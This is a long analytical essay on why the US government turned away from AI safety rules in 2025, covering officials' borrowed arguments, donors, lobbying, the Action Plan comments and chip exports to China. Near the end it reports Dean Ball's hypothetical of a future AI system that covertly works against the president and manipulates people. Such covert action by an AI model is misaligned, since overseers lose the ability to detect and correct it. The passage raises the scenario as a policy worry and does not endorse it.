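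Sacks credited the argument about balance to the entrepreneur and investor Balaji Srinivasan, whom he cited twice. Srinivasan had written that the world should expect a balance of power among many combinations of people and AI "rather than a single dominant AGI that will turn us all into paperclips". (In a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything, including people.) Sacks also borrowed Srinivasan's description of AI as "middle-to-middle", meaning that a person has to set the task at the beginning and check the result at the end. Lichtenberg (2025) pointed out this borrowing in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*.

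On Andreessen Horowitz's podcast on 28 July, twelve days before Sacks's post, Srinivasan contrasted a "monotheistic" picture of a single AGI with a "polytheistic" one (The a16z Show, *Balaji Srinivasan*, 2025). Sacks used the same contrast on the podcast in November. Srinivasan has a background in machine learning but is best known for his work in cryptocurrency. One of his interviewers in July was Martin Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who had admitted in 2024 that the firm's letter to Biden misdescribed the state of interpretability.

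Skeptical scientists had made related arguments, though on different grounds. LeCun reasons from how the systems work, Narayanan and Kapoor from how technologies spread, and Sacks from the market. Sacks's remarks about prompting and checking come close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people will stay in charge of AI and spend more time supervising it. Narayanan also points to a "big gap between models and products" in his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*. But two of the four questions in the slides' outline are how prepared we are for catastrophic risks and what policymakers should do, and Sacks's post addresses neither.

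The claim that machines have no aims of their own is closer to the scientists' arguments, since it resembles LeCun's 2019 argument that a machine need not want power. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen made a similar argument, adding that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. On the November podcast, one of the hosts quoted Mark Zuckerberg, who still employed LeCun at the time, as saying that "intelligence is not life". The idea may have passed from LeCun to Zuckerberg and on to Sacks's circle, but others could have reached it on their own, and there is no evidence of who got it from whom.

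### AGI and the disappointment with GPT-5

LeCun and Marcus had said for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022. If their arguments had persuaded White House officials, the officials would probably have called AGI remote when they wrote the new policy in January 2025 or when Vance spoke in Paris in February. Krishnan and Sacks called it remote in August, within weeks of a product launch.

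OpenAI handled the launch of GPT-5 badly. Users found silly mistakes, and some asked for the old model back. The improvement also looked small because OpenAI had released several other models since GPT-4. *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicted that Washington would wrongly conclude that progress towards AGI had stalled. The title refers to the Chinese model that had alarmed American officials in January, more than the author thought it should have.

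Industry executives were also changing their tone. Altman had written in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by August he was saying the term was not useful. An official with friends in Silicon Valley could have noticed this change without reading LeCun or Marcus. The economists' blog that reprinted Sacks's post agreed with him, and its author was pleased with GPT-5, which he thought showed steady progress and no sign of the extreme scenarios.

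Krishnan's word "proven" is too strong. One disappointing model is some evidence against AGI within months, but little evidence about whether it will arrive in the next five or ten years, which would still be soon for a government. Marcus doubted that AGI would arrive by 2027, but he put it roughly 8 to 15 years away. In his New York Times piece on GPT-5 that September, he wanted governments to rethink AI regulation, and he had been asking for more of it since 2023. Krishnan treated a similar forecast as a reason to stop worrying.

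The timing also suggests that GPT-5 didn't change the policy. Trump had revoked Biden's AI executive order in January, and the AI Action Plan came out two weeks before GPT-5's launch. Officials appear to have used the model as a better argument for a position they already held.

### Open models

Sacks likes open models for reasons that overlap with LeCun's. In August he wrote that they offer 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost and suit customers who want control over their systems. On the podcast he called open source "synonymous with freedom". He worried that one or two companies might end up dominating the market, and he thought open models would then give people an alternative they could run themselves. LeCun also worried about a few companies controlling AI.

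Sacks and LeCun differ over who else might abuse that control. Sacks feared that companies and the state would combine their power. His model for this was the "Twitter Files", internal documents that he cites as proof that officials had pressed social media companies to censor people. He called the danger "Orwellian AI" and considered it the biggest risk of the technology. He was applying to open models the Republican complaint about censorship that Trump made in his Cedar Rapids speech. LeCun's post was about companies and doesn't include this complaint.

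Sacks also had a reason related to China for supporting open models. He said that the best ones were Chinese, which he found ironic, and guessed that China might be giving away software to sell hardware. In the post and the podcast passage on open source, he did not address the main safety objection, that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The Mozilla signatories had at least addressed the abuse of open models, and their argument would have helped Sacks. He praised Meta for its open models but did not praise LeCun, who had argued for releasing them.

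### A campaign paid for by donors

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes Sacks's theory of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks claimed that donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money, had spent over $1 billion and turned Americans against AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction. She traced much of their money to a few people, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She says Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most.

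The funding is real and concentrated, but that doesn't show that it caused the public's distrust of AI. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Many differences between the two countries besides Open Philanthropy's spending could explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If he is right, any campaign to spread fear of extinction has not worked very well.

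Open Philanthropy replied that AI had great potential and "unprecedented risks", a view it said leaders across the political spectrum shared. Adelstein added that wealthy people's concern about a risk is no reason to dismiss it. The charge is about who paid for the warnings and does not address the scientific dispute.

Gebru, a skeptical scientist, had attacked the same donors in Wired in November 2022. She argued that effective altruism, whose wealthy backers included Bankman-Fried, was pushing a dangerous kind of "AI safety". Sacks probably didn't borrow from her, because she wanted companies to answer for harms such as discrimination, while he saw state laws against algorithmic discrimination as a route to "woke AI". Even if he knew her article, he would have had strong political reasons to prefer Weiss-Blatt.

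### Whom the officials credited

The table compares the officials' claims with earlier versions. The dates are for prominent statements, and someone less prominent may have made each argument sooner.

| Officials' claim | Skeptical scientists who said something similar | Others who did | Person the officials credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading companies use safety to shut out rivals | LeCun and Ng, 2023 | Andreessen, 2023; Stigler on regulation generally, 1971 | None |
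| No system is running away | LeCun, 2019; Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Andreessen, 2023; Srinivasan, 2025 | Srinivasan |
| AGI is not near | Marcus, 2022; LeCun | Industry executives after GPT-5 | Karpathy, in November 2025 |
| Open models deserve encouragement | LeCun, Ng and other Mozilla signatories, 2023 | Andreessen, 2023 | None |
| Donors manufactured the fear | Gebru, 2022, on the donors' influence | Weiss-Blatt | Weiss-Blatt |

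When a podcast host asked Sacks about predictions that AGI was two years away, he cited Karpathy. According to StationLM's transcript, he said Karpathy now thought AGI was "at least a decade away" because reinforcement learning, the training of models by rewarding good results, has its limits. Sacks concluded that AI would keep learning differently from people and would therefore complement them. Here he did rely on a scientist's authority on a technical question, and he gave a reason for the scientist's view. But Karpathy made the forecast in an October interview, two months after Sacks had declared the doomers wrong. The forecast also doesn't imply that AGI will be safe when it comes.

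Kratsios's two speeches and Sacks's August post don't mention LeCun, Ng, Marcus, Narayanan or Kapoor. StationLM's list of people mentioned in the November podcast includes Karpathy, Srinivasan, Altman and Zuckerberg, but none of those five. No public example has surfaced of Sacks citing LeCun, or of Krishnan citing Narayanan or Kapoor. This is weak evidence that they never did, because both men posted often on X and newspapers seldom report a repost without comment. The evidence is weaker still for Ng and Marcus, because their absence from a few speeches and one podcast is little evidence about years of posts.

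### What the resemblance proves

The scientists could still have mattered a great deal. By 2025 Hinton had a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award, and an official with no scientific training who dismissed his fears as those of a cult would normally have looked foolish. LeCun's dissent protected such officials even when they didn't name him, because journalists and senators already knew that the experts disagreed. LeCun helped the capture argument even more. When Andreessen says that regulation protects incumbents, listeners remember that he invests in their competitors. LeCun worked for Meta, which had its own interest in open models, but he had also worked on neural networks for decades and sounded like a scientist defending open research.

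The officials were also well placed to know LeCun's views. Krishnan joined Andreessen Horowitz as a general partner in 2021 and went to the White House after Trump appointed him in December 2024, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. He was a partner when the firm sent Biden its letter, which LeCun signed.

But people who start from similar premises often reach similar conclusions. Venture capitalists fund startups, which dislike compliance costs, and capture theory has explained since 1971 why big firms might welcome those costs. None of this requires a view on whether AI could escape human control.

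Kratsios is a good example of an official whose argument resembles the scientists' but originated independently. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said that "use-case and sector-specific regulation" best allows adoption, which sounds like Ng's advice to regulate applications and leave the technology alone. But Kratsios was chief technology officer in Trump's first term when the White House budget office issued its "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications" in 2020, three years before Ng criticized Biden's order. In the same speech, Kratsios said that a focus on "speculative risks" entrenches incumbents, and he grouped AI safety with climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". LeCun could have made the remark about incumbents, but grouping safety with climate and equity is Republican politics, and few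 of the scientists would have accepted it.

The officials also left out most of what the scientists asked for, including the federal agency Marcus proposed and the laws on AI applications that Ng wanted. An official persuaded by their reasoning would probably have mentioned some of these requests, while one who needed arguments against a rule he already disliked would have ignored them. The omission counts against the scientists' influence but doesn't rule it out, because officials quote selectively even from experts who persuaded them.

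Shared mistakes are better evidence of borrowing than shared correct claims, which may come from a common source. Scholars who compare old manuscripts rely on shared mistakes because two scribes are unlikely to make the same one independently. The skeptics' record contains such a mistake, the claim in Andreessen Horowitz's letter that researchers had solved the problem of seeing inside AI models. If Sacks or Krishnan had repeated it, the letter would be the likely source. Sacks instead put his name to an AI Action Plan that called for breakthroughs in interpretability. Distinctive wording can also reveal a source. "Middle-to-middle" is unusual enough to point to Srinivasan even if he had not been credited, while "regulatory capture" could have come from an economics textbook.

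Even proof that officials borrowed the scientists' arguments would not show what effect those arguments had. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 texts by leading AI executives sentence by sentence, but declined to say how they had affected their audiences because that would require a different kind of evidence. For the officials, such evidence might be a record of someone in the White House answering Hinton's warnings by pointing out that LeCun disagreed. Sacks could have given that answer publicly when the podcast host asked him about imminent AGI, but he talked about Karpathy and Srinivasan instead.

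## Who held office, who had access and who spent money

The people who made federal AI policy in 2025 came mostly from venture capital and technology companies. The four most prominent officials were two investors, a technology executive and a think-tank writer, none of whom had been an AI researcher. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that organised the 2023 letter to Biden, had unusually good access to the White House. This access supports the lobbying explanation, though less than it first appears to. Companies asked the administration for conflicting things, and the man who drafted most of the AI Action Plan, in explaining his motives, gave more weight to Biden's equity policies than to any donor or scientist.

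### Four officials

David Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and co-hosts All-In, a podcast popular with investors. Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios was chief financial officer of an investment company before he entered government, according to *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists*. He spent most of the Biden years at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI laboratories.

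We can't infer what an official thinks about safety testing from his old employer, as Scale illustrates. Its head, Alexandr Wang, had strongly agreed with parts of Biden's order, and the company sells evaluations of AI models, so it could gain if the government wanted more of them.

The fourth official, Dean Ball, wrote most of the Action Plan. The National Cryptologic Foundation, in a speaker biography, calls him its "primary staff drafter". He had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and published a newsletter on AI policy. He joined the White House science office in mid-April 2025 and announced his departure on 11 August, thanking Kratsios and Sacks, as MeriTalk reported. He is well placed to describe how the plan came about, but much less so the repeal of Biden's order, because he arrived three months after Trump revoked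 it and two months after Vance spoke in Paris.

White House staffing suggests that competition with China was not the main driver. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave a few weeks after leaving, Ball said that in most administrations the science office is the little brother of the National Security Council. But in late May 2025 Marco Rubio reorganised the council, much of its technology work passed to the science office, and anything "vaguely AI-related" came to Ball by default. Rubio still signed the plan, and his reasons for the reorganisation went well beyond AI. Even so, a White House that saw AI mainly as a contest with Beijing would probably have given the work to national security specialists, not to an adviser whose background, by his own account, was in state and local policy.

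If partisan politics drove the turn, we would expect loyalists to get the jobs. Ball said the personnel office asked candidates questions meant to test their loyalty to the president and whether they could predict his position on an issue they had never discussed with him. He added that every administration does this, so his account shows that the White House wanted obedient staff, but not what it wanted them to do about AI.

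### The science council

On his first day Trump revoked the order behind Biden's PCAST, the president's formal science panel, and he set up his own that same week. But he appointed no members until March 2026. The council therefore had nobody on it when he revoked Biden's AI order, when the Commerce Department renamed AISI, or when the White House published the Action Plan, so it can't have pressed for or argued against any of these decisions.

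Sacks and Kratsios chair the council. The table sorts its first 13 members, whom the White House listed in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

| Background | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), David Friedberg (co-host of All-In) | 2 |
| Founders or executives of companies that sell AI, chips or computing | Sergey Brin (Google), Safra Catz and Larry Ellison (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 7 |
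| Founders or executives in other fields | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo, nuclear power), Fred Ehrsam (Coinbase, cryptocurrency), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, fusion energy) | 3 |
| Academic scientists outside AI | John Martinis (physics) | 1 |
| Academic AI researchers | None | 0 |

Scientific American also counted 12 executives and one academic researcher, according to Daring Fireball's *Appointees to Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Martinis is a Nobel laureate known for quantum computing. Some of the executives also have technical training, since Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard hold doctorates from MIT. The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House said it would soon appoint more, as FedScoop reported.

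Officials who wanted scientific authority for ignoring Hinton could have appointed Ng to the council, for example, since he had praised their policy, but they didn't do so in the first round. They did appoint Zuckerberg, who employed LeCun until 2025, and Andreessen, whose firm had put LeCun's name on its letter. Both had brought LeCun's views to Washington's attention in their own way. Sacks called the 13 appointees "the world's most accomplished leaders in science and technology", according to NTD's *Trump Appoints Major Tech Leaders to White House Council*, so he apparently didn't see the lack of AI researchers as a problem.

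A skeptic could influence policy without holding a post. White House visitor logs might show such contacts, but Trump, unlike Biden, has not published them.

### Why Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump

AI was one of several grievances Andreessen and Horowitz had with Biden. On a podcast in July 2024, they said they would support any candidate who backed their "little tech" agenda, meaning the interests of startups, and complained about Biden's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile commentary, points out that Andreessen had sat for years on the board of Meta, a very large company. Andreessen and Horowitz also objected to a Biden proposal to tax the unrealised gains of very rich people, a serious matter for anyone who owns shares in startups.

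Five months later, after Trump's election, Andreessen gave AI a larger part in his account. He told the journalist Bari Weiss that he and his partner had met Biden officials in May 2024 and found the meetings "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He described young staff who were "out for blood", and said he left believing that they wanted the government to control AI and decide which companies would succeed. He said the meetings played a key role in his endorsement of Trump.

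Sam Altman disputed Andreessen's account, All Global News reported. Altman had a reason to deny it, because OpenAI was the obvious candidate for one of the favoured companies. Andreessen was by then advising the incoming president, and a vivid story about a frightening predecessor made his choice of president look better. The Biden administration's public conduct doesn't fit the account very well. Its executive order on AI created no licensing power, and its Commerce Department later advised against restricting open-weight models. An official might still have said something alarming in a private meeting.

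Trump promised to repeal the order before Andreessen's meetings took place, so the meetings can't explain the promise, even if Andreessen remembered them accurately. Andreessen's support for Trump after the meetings may have made the promise harder to break.

Andreessen's support brought him close to the new administration. He gave $4.5 million to Right for America, a political committee supporting Trump, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence. In December 2024, while the transition team was choosing officials and preparing the first day's orders, he said he was spending about half his time helping Trump at Mar-a-Lago (Pringle, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says half of his time goes to helping Trump*).

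By February 2026, senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly called Andreessen Horowitz before any other outsider when they were considering a move that could affect AI companies, according to current and former aides who spoke to Bloomberg Law for *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). They usually spoke to Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. This is the best available evidence of access, though it describes habits a year after the repeal. Asking the firm how it would react didn't mean doing what it wanted, but it gave the firm a chance to object before other outsiders knew about the proposal.

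No similar report describes officials ringing a university.

### What the money bought, and when

Elon Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump win in 2024, far more than any other technology donor. He had signed the pause letter, and in August 2024 he supported SB 1047, the California bill that Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against. If donations alone had determined Trump's AI policy, his largest donor would have pushed it towards more caution. But Musk also wanted other things from Trump, such as a smaller government, and nothing suggests that he made AI rules a condition of his support.

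Donations to Trump's inauguration don't match the donors' views on AI either. Meta, Amazon and Altman each gave $1 million, though Altman had signed the extinction statement and Meta's chief AI scientist had ridiculed it. Companies have plenty of other reasons to give, since they may need a president's goodwill on tariffs, mergers and contracts.

Lobbying spending is more informative, because companies have to disclose the subjects they lobby on. OpenSecrets, which compiles the disclosures, counted 458 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, and Meta spent $24.4 million in 2024. The dollar figures cover everything each company lobbied on, and the forms don't show how much went to AI or what the lobbyists asked for. Meta's budget also covers privacy, competition law and children's safety, so we can learn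 very little from its total about lobbying on Executive Order 14110.

The largest sums devoted to AI policy came after the main decisions of 2025. Leading the Future, a network of political committees opposed to strict AI rules, launched in August 2025, after the Action Plan was published, with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. In the following weeks, Meta announced its own committees for state elections. These committees may strongly influence members of Congress and state legislators facing election in 2026, but they came too late to have caused the repeal. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, so AI companies are now funding both sides.

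### What 10,068 submissions asked for

In February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what the Action Plan should contain. The comment period ended on 15 March, and NITRD, which coordinates the government's computing research, published 10,068 responses. Paul McCartney, the governor of New York and Altman each wrote or co-signed a response, according to Tech Brew's *Everybody has opinions on Trump’s forthcoming AI Action Plan* (2025).

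Most of the responses had little to do with catastrophic risk. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to sort them for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). It found that 93% came from individuals, and that about 95% of those concerned copyright. Organisations sent 721. From all the responses, IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations, of which 605 were about gathering evidence of AI's risks. Respondents asked the government to require tests of advanced models, set up a system for reporting incidents, pay for interpretability research, and fully fund a centre of experts such as AISI. Frontier developers tended to avoid the subject of gathering evidence of risks.

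In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) found hardly any advocacy for safety among companies other than Anthropic. Anthropic asked the government to preserve AISI and said developers should have to test their systems if evidence emerged of critical national security risks. Microsoft wanted a properly funded NIST, IBM preferred voluntary assessments to compulsory audits, and the venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation of any kind. The researchers read 45 submissions closely and had a language model sort the rest by outlook. The paper had no formal review, and the two models they compared gave the same outlook for only about 85% of submissions, so the close reading deserves more weight than the counts.

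Meyer (2025) also wrote, when the comment period closed, that the biggest companies didn't "all want the same things". Their differences usually followed from their business models. Meta, which gives models away, opposed export controls on them, while Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, asked for restrictions on exporting the weights of some powerful models. Someone as suspicious as Sacks would say that Anthropic's position was as self-serving as Meta's, and that claim is hard to disprove.

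Andreessen Horowitz told the White House that developers should not face regulatory hoops "based on speculative fear". Its submission brought the skeptics' central claim into the official process, in an investor's words and without the scientific reasoning behind it. Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" in June expressed a similar idea, though he could have reached it without reading the submission.

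The table below compares some of the main requests with the plan. It relies mostly on the submissions that Carvão and colleagues read and on a comparison by IAPP, which examined about 755 submissions from organisations.

| Request | Who made it | What the administration did by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Told agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when handing out money |
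| Promote open models | Meta, IBM, Cloudflare | Adopted as a goal |
| Keep AISI | Anthropic | Kept it as CAISI |
| Require tests for dangerous abilities | Anthropic, if evidence of serious risk emerged; some safety groups | Refused; testing stayed voluntary |
| Fund data centres and the electricity for them | Most large companies | Adopted, and promised faster permits |
| Support academic research on AI | Universities, IFP's "academia" group | Adopted in principle |
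| Require audits for bias | Civil rights groups | Did the reverse, and asked NIST to delete references to DEI |
| Protect copyright | Nearly all the individuals | Left out |
| Pass a federal privacy law | Many organisations | Left out |
| Fight "woke AI" | A few organisations | Made it a priority and issued an order |

Companies benefited most from this. Hardly any organisation had asked for a campaign against "woke AI" (last row), yet it became the subject of an executive order, a stronger instrument than anything in the plan. Trump had promised free speech in AI during his election campaign, and he followed his own politics on the one subject where they clearly differed from what commenters wanted.

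In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used a computer to compare the topics in the submissions with those in the plan. They concluded that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns with security, policies and development, and gives less room to individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives. But counting topics doesn't show which side people took, so a company demanding export controls and a company denouncing them would both register as concerned with exports.

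A match between a group's requests and a policy does not by itself show that the group influenced it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) recounts the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule can agree with one group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator. Computational studies of large numbers of comments have found at best weak links between what people request and what final rules contain. In a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Those agencies were writing regulations and had a legal duty to consider public comments, while the people writing the Action Plan were advising the rest of the government and had no such duty.

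### One request, followed through

State AI laws make a good test because the companies agreed about them more than about almost anything else. Google asked for federal law to override them, as Axios reported in *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Meta warned of an unworkable regulatory environment. OpenAI complained about a patchwork of state rules and, in the same submission, proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz argued that Washington should regulate the market for models because it is national. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, defended the states' efforts to address fairness.

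The companies had asked for an override of state AI laws, and they got part of what they wanted. Officials wanted something similar, but the Senate had stripped a ban on such laws from Trump's tax bill. Three weeks later, officials used the Action Plan to tell the budget office to work with agencies that fund AI projects, so that those agencies would consider a state's regulatory climate and limit funding where its rules might make the money less effective. They also asked the Federal Communications Commission to check whether state laws interfered with its work. IAPP counts this among the administration's own ideas, since it went as far as officials could go without Congress.

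The administration would probably have wanted to limit state AI regulation even without the companies' submissions. Trump told agencies in January to remove barriers to innovation, and Vance attacked excessive regulation in February, before most companies had filed anything. But Republicans often prefer to leave matters to the states, and here the administration did the opposite, to the advantage of large companies. That supports the lobbying explanation more strongly than the match between the submissions and the plan does.

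Ball, the plan's main drafter, opposed giving the industry the federal override of state laws it wanted in return for very little. In an interview with two law professors for *Scaling Laws*, recorded on his last day in the White House (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball 2025), he recalled telling a reporter in December 2024 that a moratorium on state laws wouldn't work politically and wasn't right as policy. He called it "complete insanity" to give companies a federal override and protection from lawsuits in return for publishing some documents about their models. Trump nevertheless called for a single federal framework to replace state laws in his speech launching the plan, and Ball insisted that the president personally cared about it and wasn't just reading a speechwriter's line.

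Ng also regretted that the Senate had rejected the ban. The companies' submissions suggest that he was one of many advocates, and a late one, since he gave his reasons after the vote. Someone who read only the plan and Ng's newsletter might conclude that officials had listened to a distinguished scientist.

### What the drafter says influenced him

Ball told Statecraft that he "held the pen", so his account deserves some weight. When two agencies wanted different wording, he chose between them. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, which kept outsiders and unsympathetic civil servants from commenting on the whole draft. By late April, about three-quarters of the draft matched the version published in July.

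Ball had started work in mid-April. Two weeks was too little time to write a national strategy from scratch, and he said he had done most of the research behind it before he joined. In his view, the White House is a bad place to develop ideas, so people have to arrive with them ready. He found some of the public submissions extremely useful, such as those on data-centre electricity, a subject he had to learn quickly. The submissions probably changed less on the questions he already knew. If anyone outside government shaped the plan's approach to safety, they most likely did so earlier, through what Ball read and whom he argued with as a writer.

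He did not name a skeptical scientist as an influence in either interview. He gave a different reason for disliking Biden's approach, saying that people worried about catastrophic risk had served as "useful idiots" for others who wanted to put a political agenda into AI systems. According to him, a Biden official worried about biological weapons would always also worry that a model might misgender someone. He said this was part of why he had gone into AI policy.

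That is a partisan objection in the broad sense, and it doesn't depend on thinking the danger imaginary. Ball seems to have thought much of it real. In November 2024 he had published proposals for how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously, and he told Statecraft that he still felt "great" about the idea that Republicans might be better at it than Democrats. Ball, the plan's author, objected less to the safety advocates' fears than to their allies, which may be the best explanation yet for why the plan attacks Biden's "dangerous" policies but also includes research on controlling AI systems.

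He also told the law professors that, in the long run, politicians will need a better argument than "China, China, China", which he thought both parties used because they couldn't agree on anything else. If he's right, competition with China held together a coalition of libertarian investors, conservatives who distrust big technology companies, and security hawks. They could all sign a document about beating Beijing even if they would have disagreed over one about risk. The China argument could have united them without being the reason for the policy.

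Ball was describing his most important piece of work shortly after finishing it. If he wanted credit for the plan, he had no reason to say that a lobbyist or a professor gave him the ideas. He also wouldn't repeat what colleagues had said in private. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on AI policy, according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*. But he gave both interviews about ten months earlier, and in one of them he was rude about the sort of deal AI companies would like, so he probably wasn't seeking a job at one then.

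He described the January repeal briefly, telling Statecraft that Biden's order had been "unpopular in Silicon Valley". The remark is second-hand, since the decision was made before he arrived, but it's notable that this description came to mind.

One of Ball's worries would have been familiar to Hinton. He asked the law professors to imagine an AI system, several generations from now, that works against the president so subtly that nobody can tell. He raised the example to defend the order on "woke AI", and the culprit in it was whoever had programmed the system that way. But he was also asking what is really going on inside these systems and whether they might be manipulating us, and the administration he worked for had repealed the order that required developers to report the results of their own tests.

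## Whether the stated reasons fit the administration's other decisions

Trump approved sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China in December 2025, which fits poorly with the claim that officials abandoned AI safety rules to beat China. The administration spent 2025 cutting research, which would be surprising if officials had turned against those rules out of respect for scientists. The partisan and lobbying explanations also fit imperfectly, since Republicans fought one another over AI and some decisions hurt leading firms.

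Governments are often inconsistent, because departments pursue conflicting aims and a president may give up one goal for another. A decision that doesn't fit an explanation therefore makes that explanation less likely but doesn't refute it.

### The race argument and DeepSeek

Officials argued that safety rules take developers' time and money, and that because China won't burden its own companies, each American rule narrows America's lead. At Davos in January 2026, Sacks said that with "1,200 different AI laws in the states" the country "could lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). He called the pessimism of AI doomers a "self-inflicted injury".

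Biden's order asked developers of the largest models to report on tests that several of them were already running, so the order can't have slowed them much. Sacks's argument is stronger against the stricter rules he expected to come later.

China does regulate its AI companies. The Communist Party's leadership has called for oversight systems to ensure that AI is safe, and China licenses certain AI systems. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. Sacks could reply that Chinese regulators care more about politically unwelcome content than about catastrophe, but companies still have to comply with their rules.

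DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, made the argument much more persuasive when it released R1 and claimed to have built its models cheaply with less capable chips. By 27 January its app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's store, according to Grant's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, a sympathetic account of the new policy. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value that day, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

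Sacks wrote on X that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which he said had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. But Trump had promised the repeal nearly fourteen months earlier and signed it a week before the panic, so Sacks was using DeepSeek to justify a decision already made. Although R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could build excellent models, it was no evidence that reporting test results had slowed an American one.

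DeepSeek may have had more effect on later decisions. Six months after it released R1, an open-weight model, officials made American open-weight models a goal of the AI Action Plan. Since 2023, LeCun had wanted governments to leave open-weight models alone, and he took R1 as a sign that open models were overtaking closed ones. But an official who wanted an American answer to DeepSeek could have reached the same policy regardless of LeCun's views on extinction.

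### Selling chips to the rival

Chip exports are a good test of the China explanation because chips are the part of AI in which China is furthest behind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire argued that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity. He added that DeepSeek's chief executive and China's premier had both called chip controls their country's biggest constraint in AI.

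The table lists the administration's main decisions on chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with Biden's limits on sales to China. The H200 is much stronger, and Blackwell is the generation after it.

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access | Did Nvidia want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Require licences for the H20 | Tighter | No |
| May 2025 | Withdraw Biden's rule on worldwide chip sales | Little direct change | Yes |
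| July 2025 | Allow H20 sales again | Looser | Yes |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Allow H200 sales, then set conditions | Looser | Yes, though it had also asked to sell Blackwell |
| Up to November 2026 | Refuse to allow Blackwell sales | Unchanged | No |
| November 2026 | Restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries | Tighter | Probably not |

Biden's Commerce Department had issued the rule on worldwide sales, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before he left office. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips through third countries. Trump's Commerce Department withdrew it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence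 Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

Someone who put the race with China first could have supported the withdrawal. On the same day, the bureau warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, promised to share American AI with trusted countries "while keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries". That policy is coherent, but it was also the one Nvidia wanted. Anthropic had asked the department to keep and strengthen Biden's rule.

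The H200 decision is much harder to reconcile with Kessler's promise. Trump announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. He said Xi Jinping had responded positively and that the sales would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell more powerful H200 GPUs* (2025). These reasons are economic, and none is about staying ahead of China.

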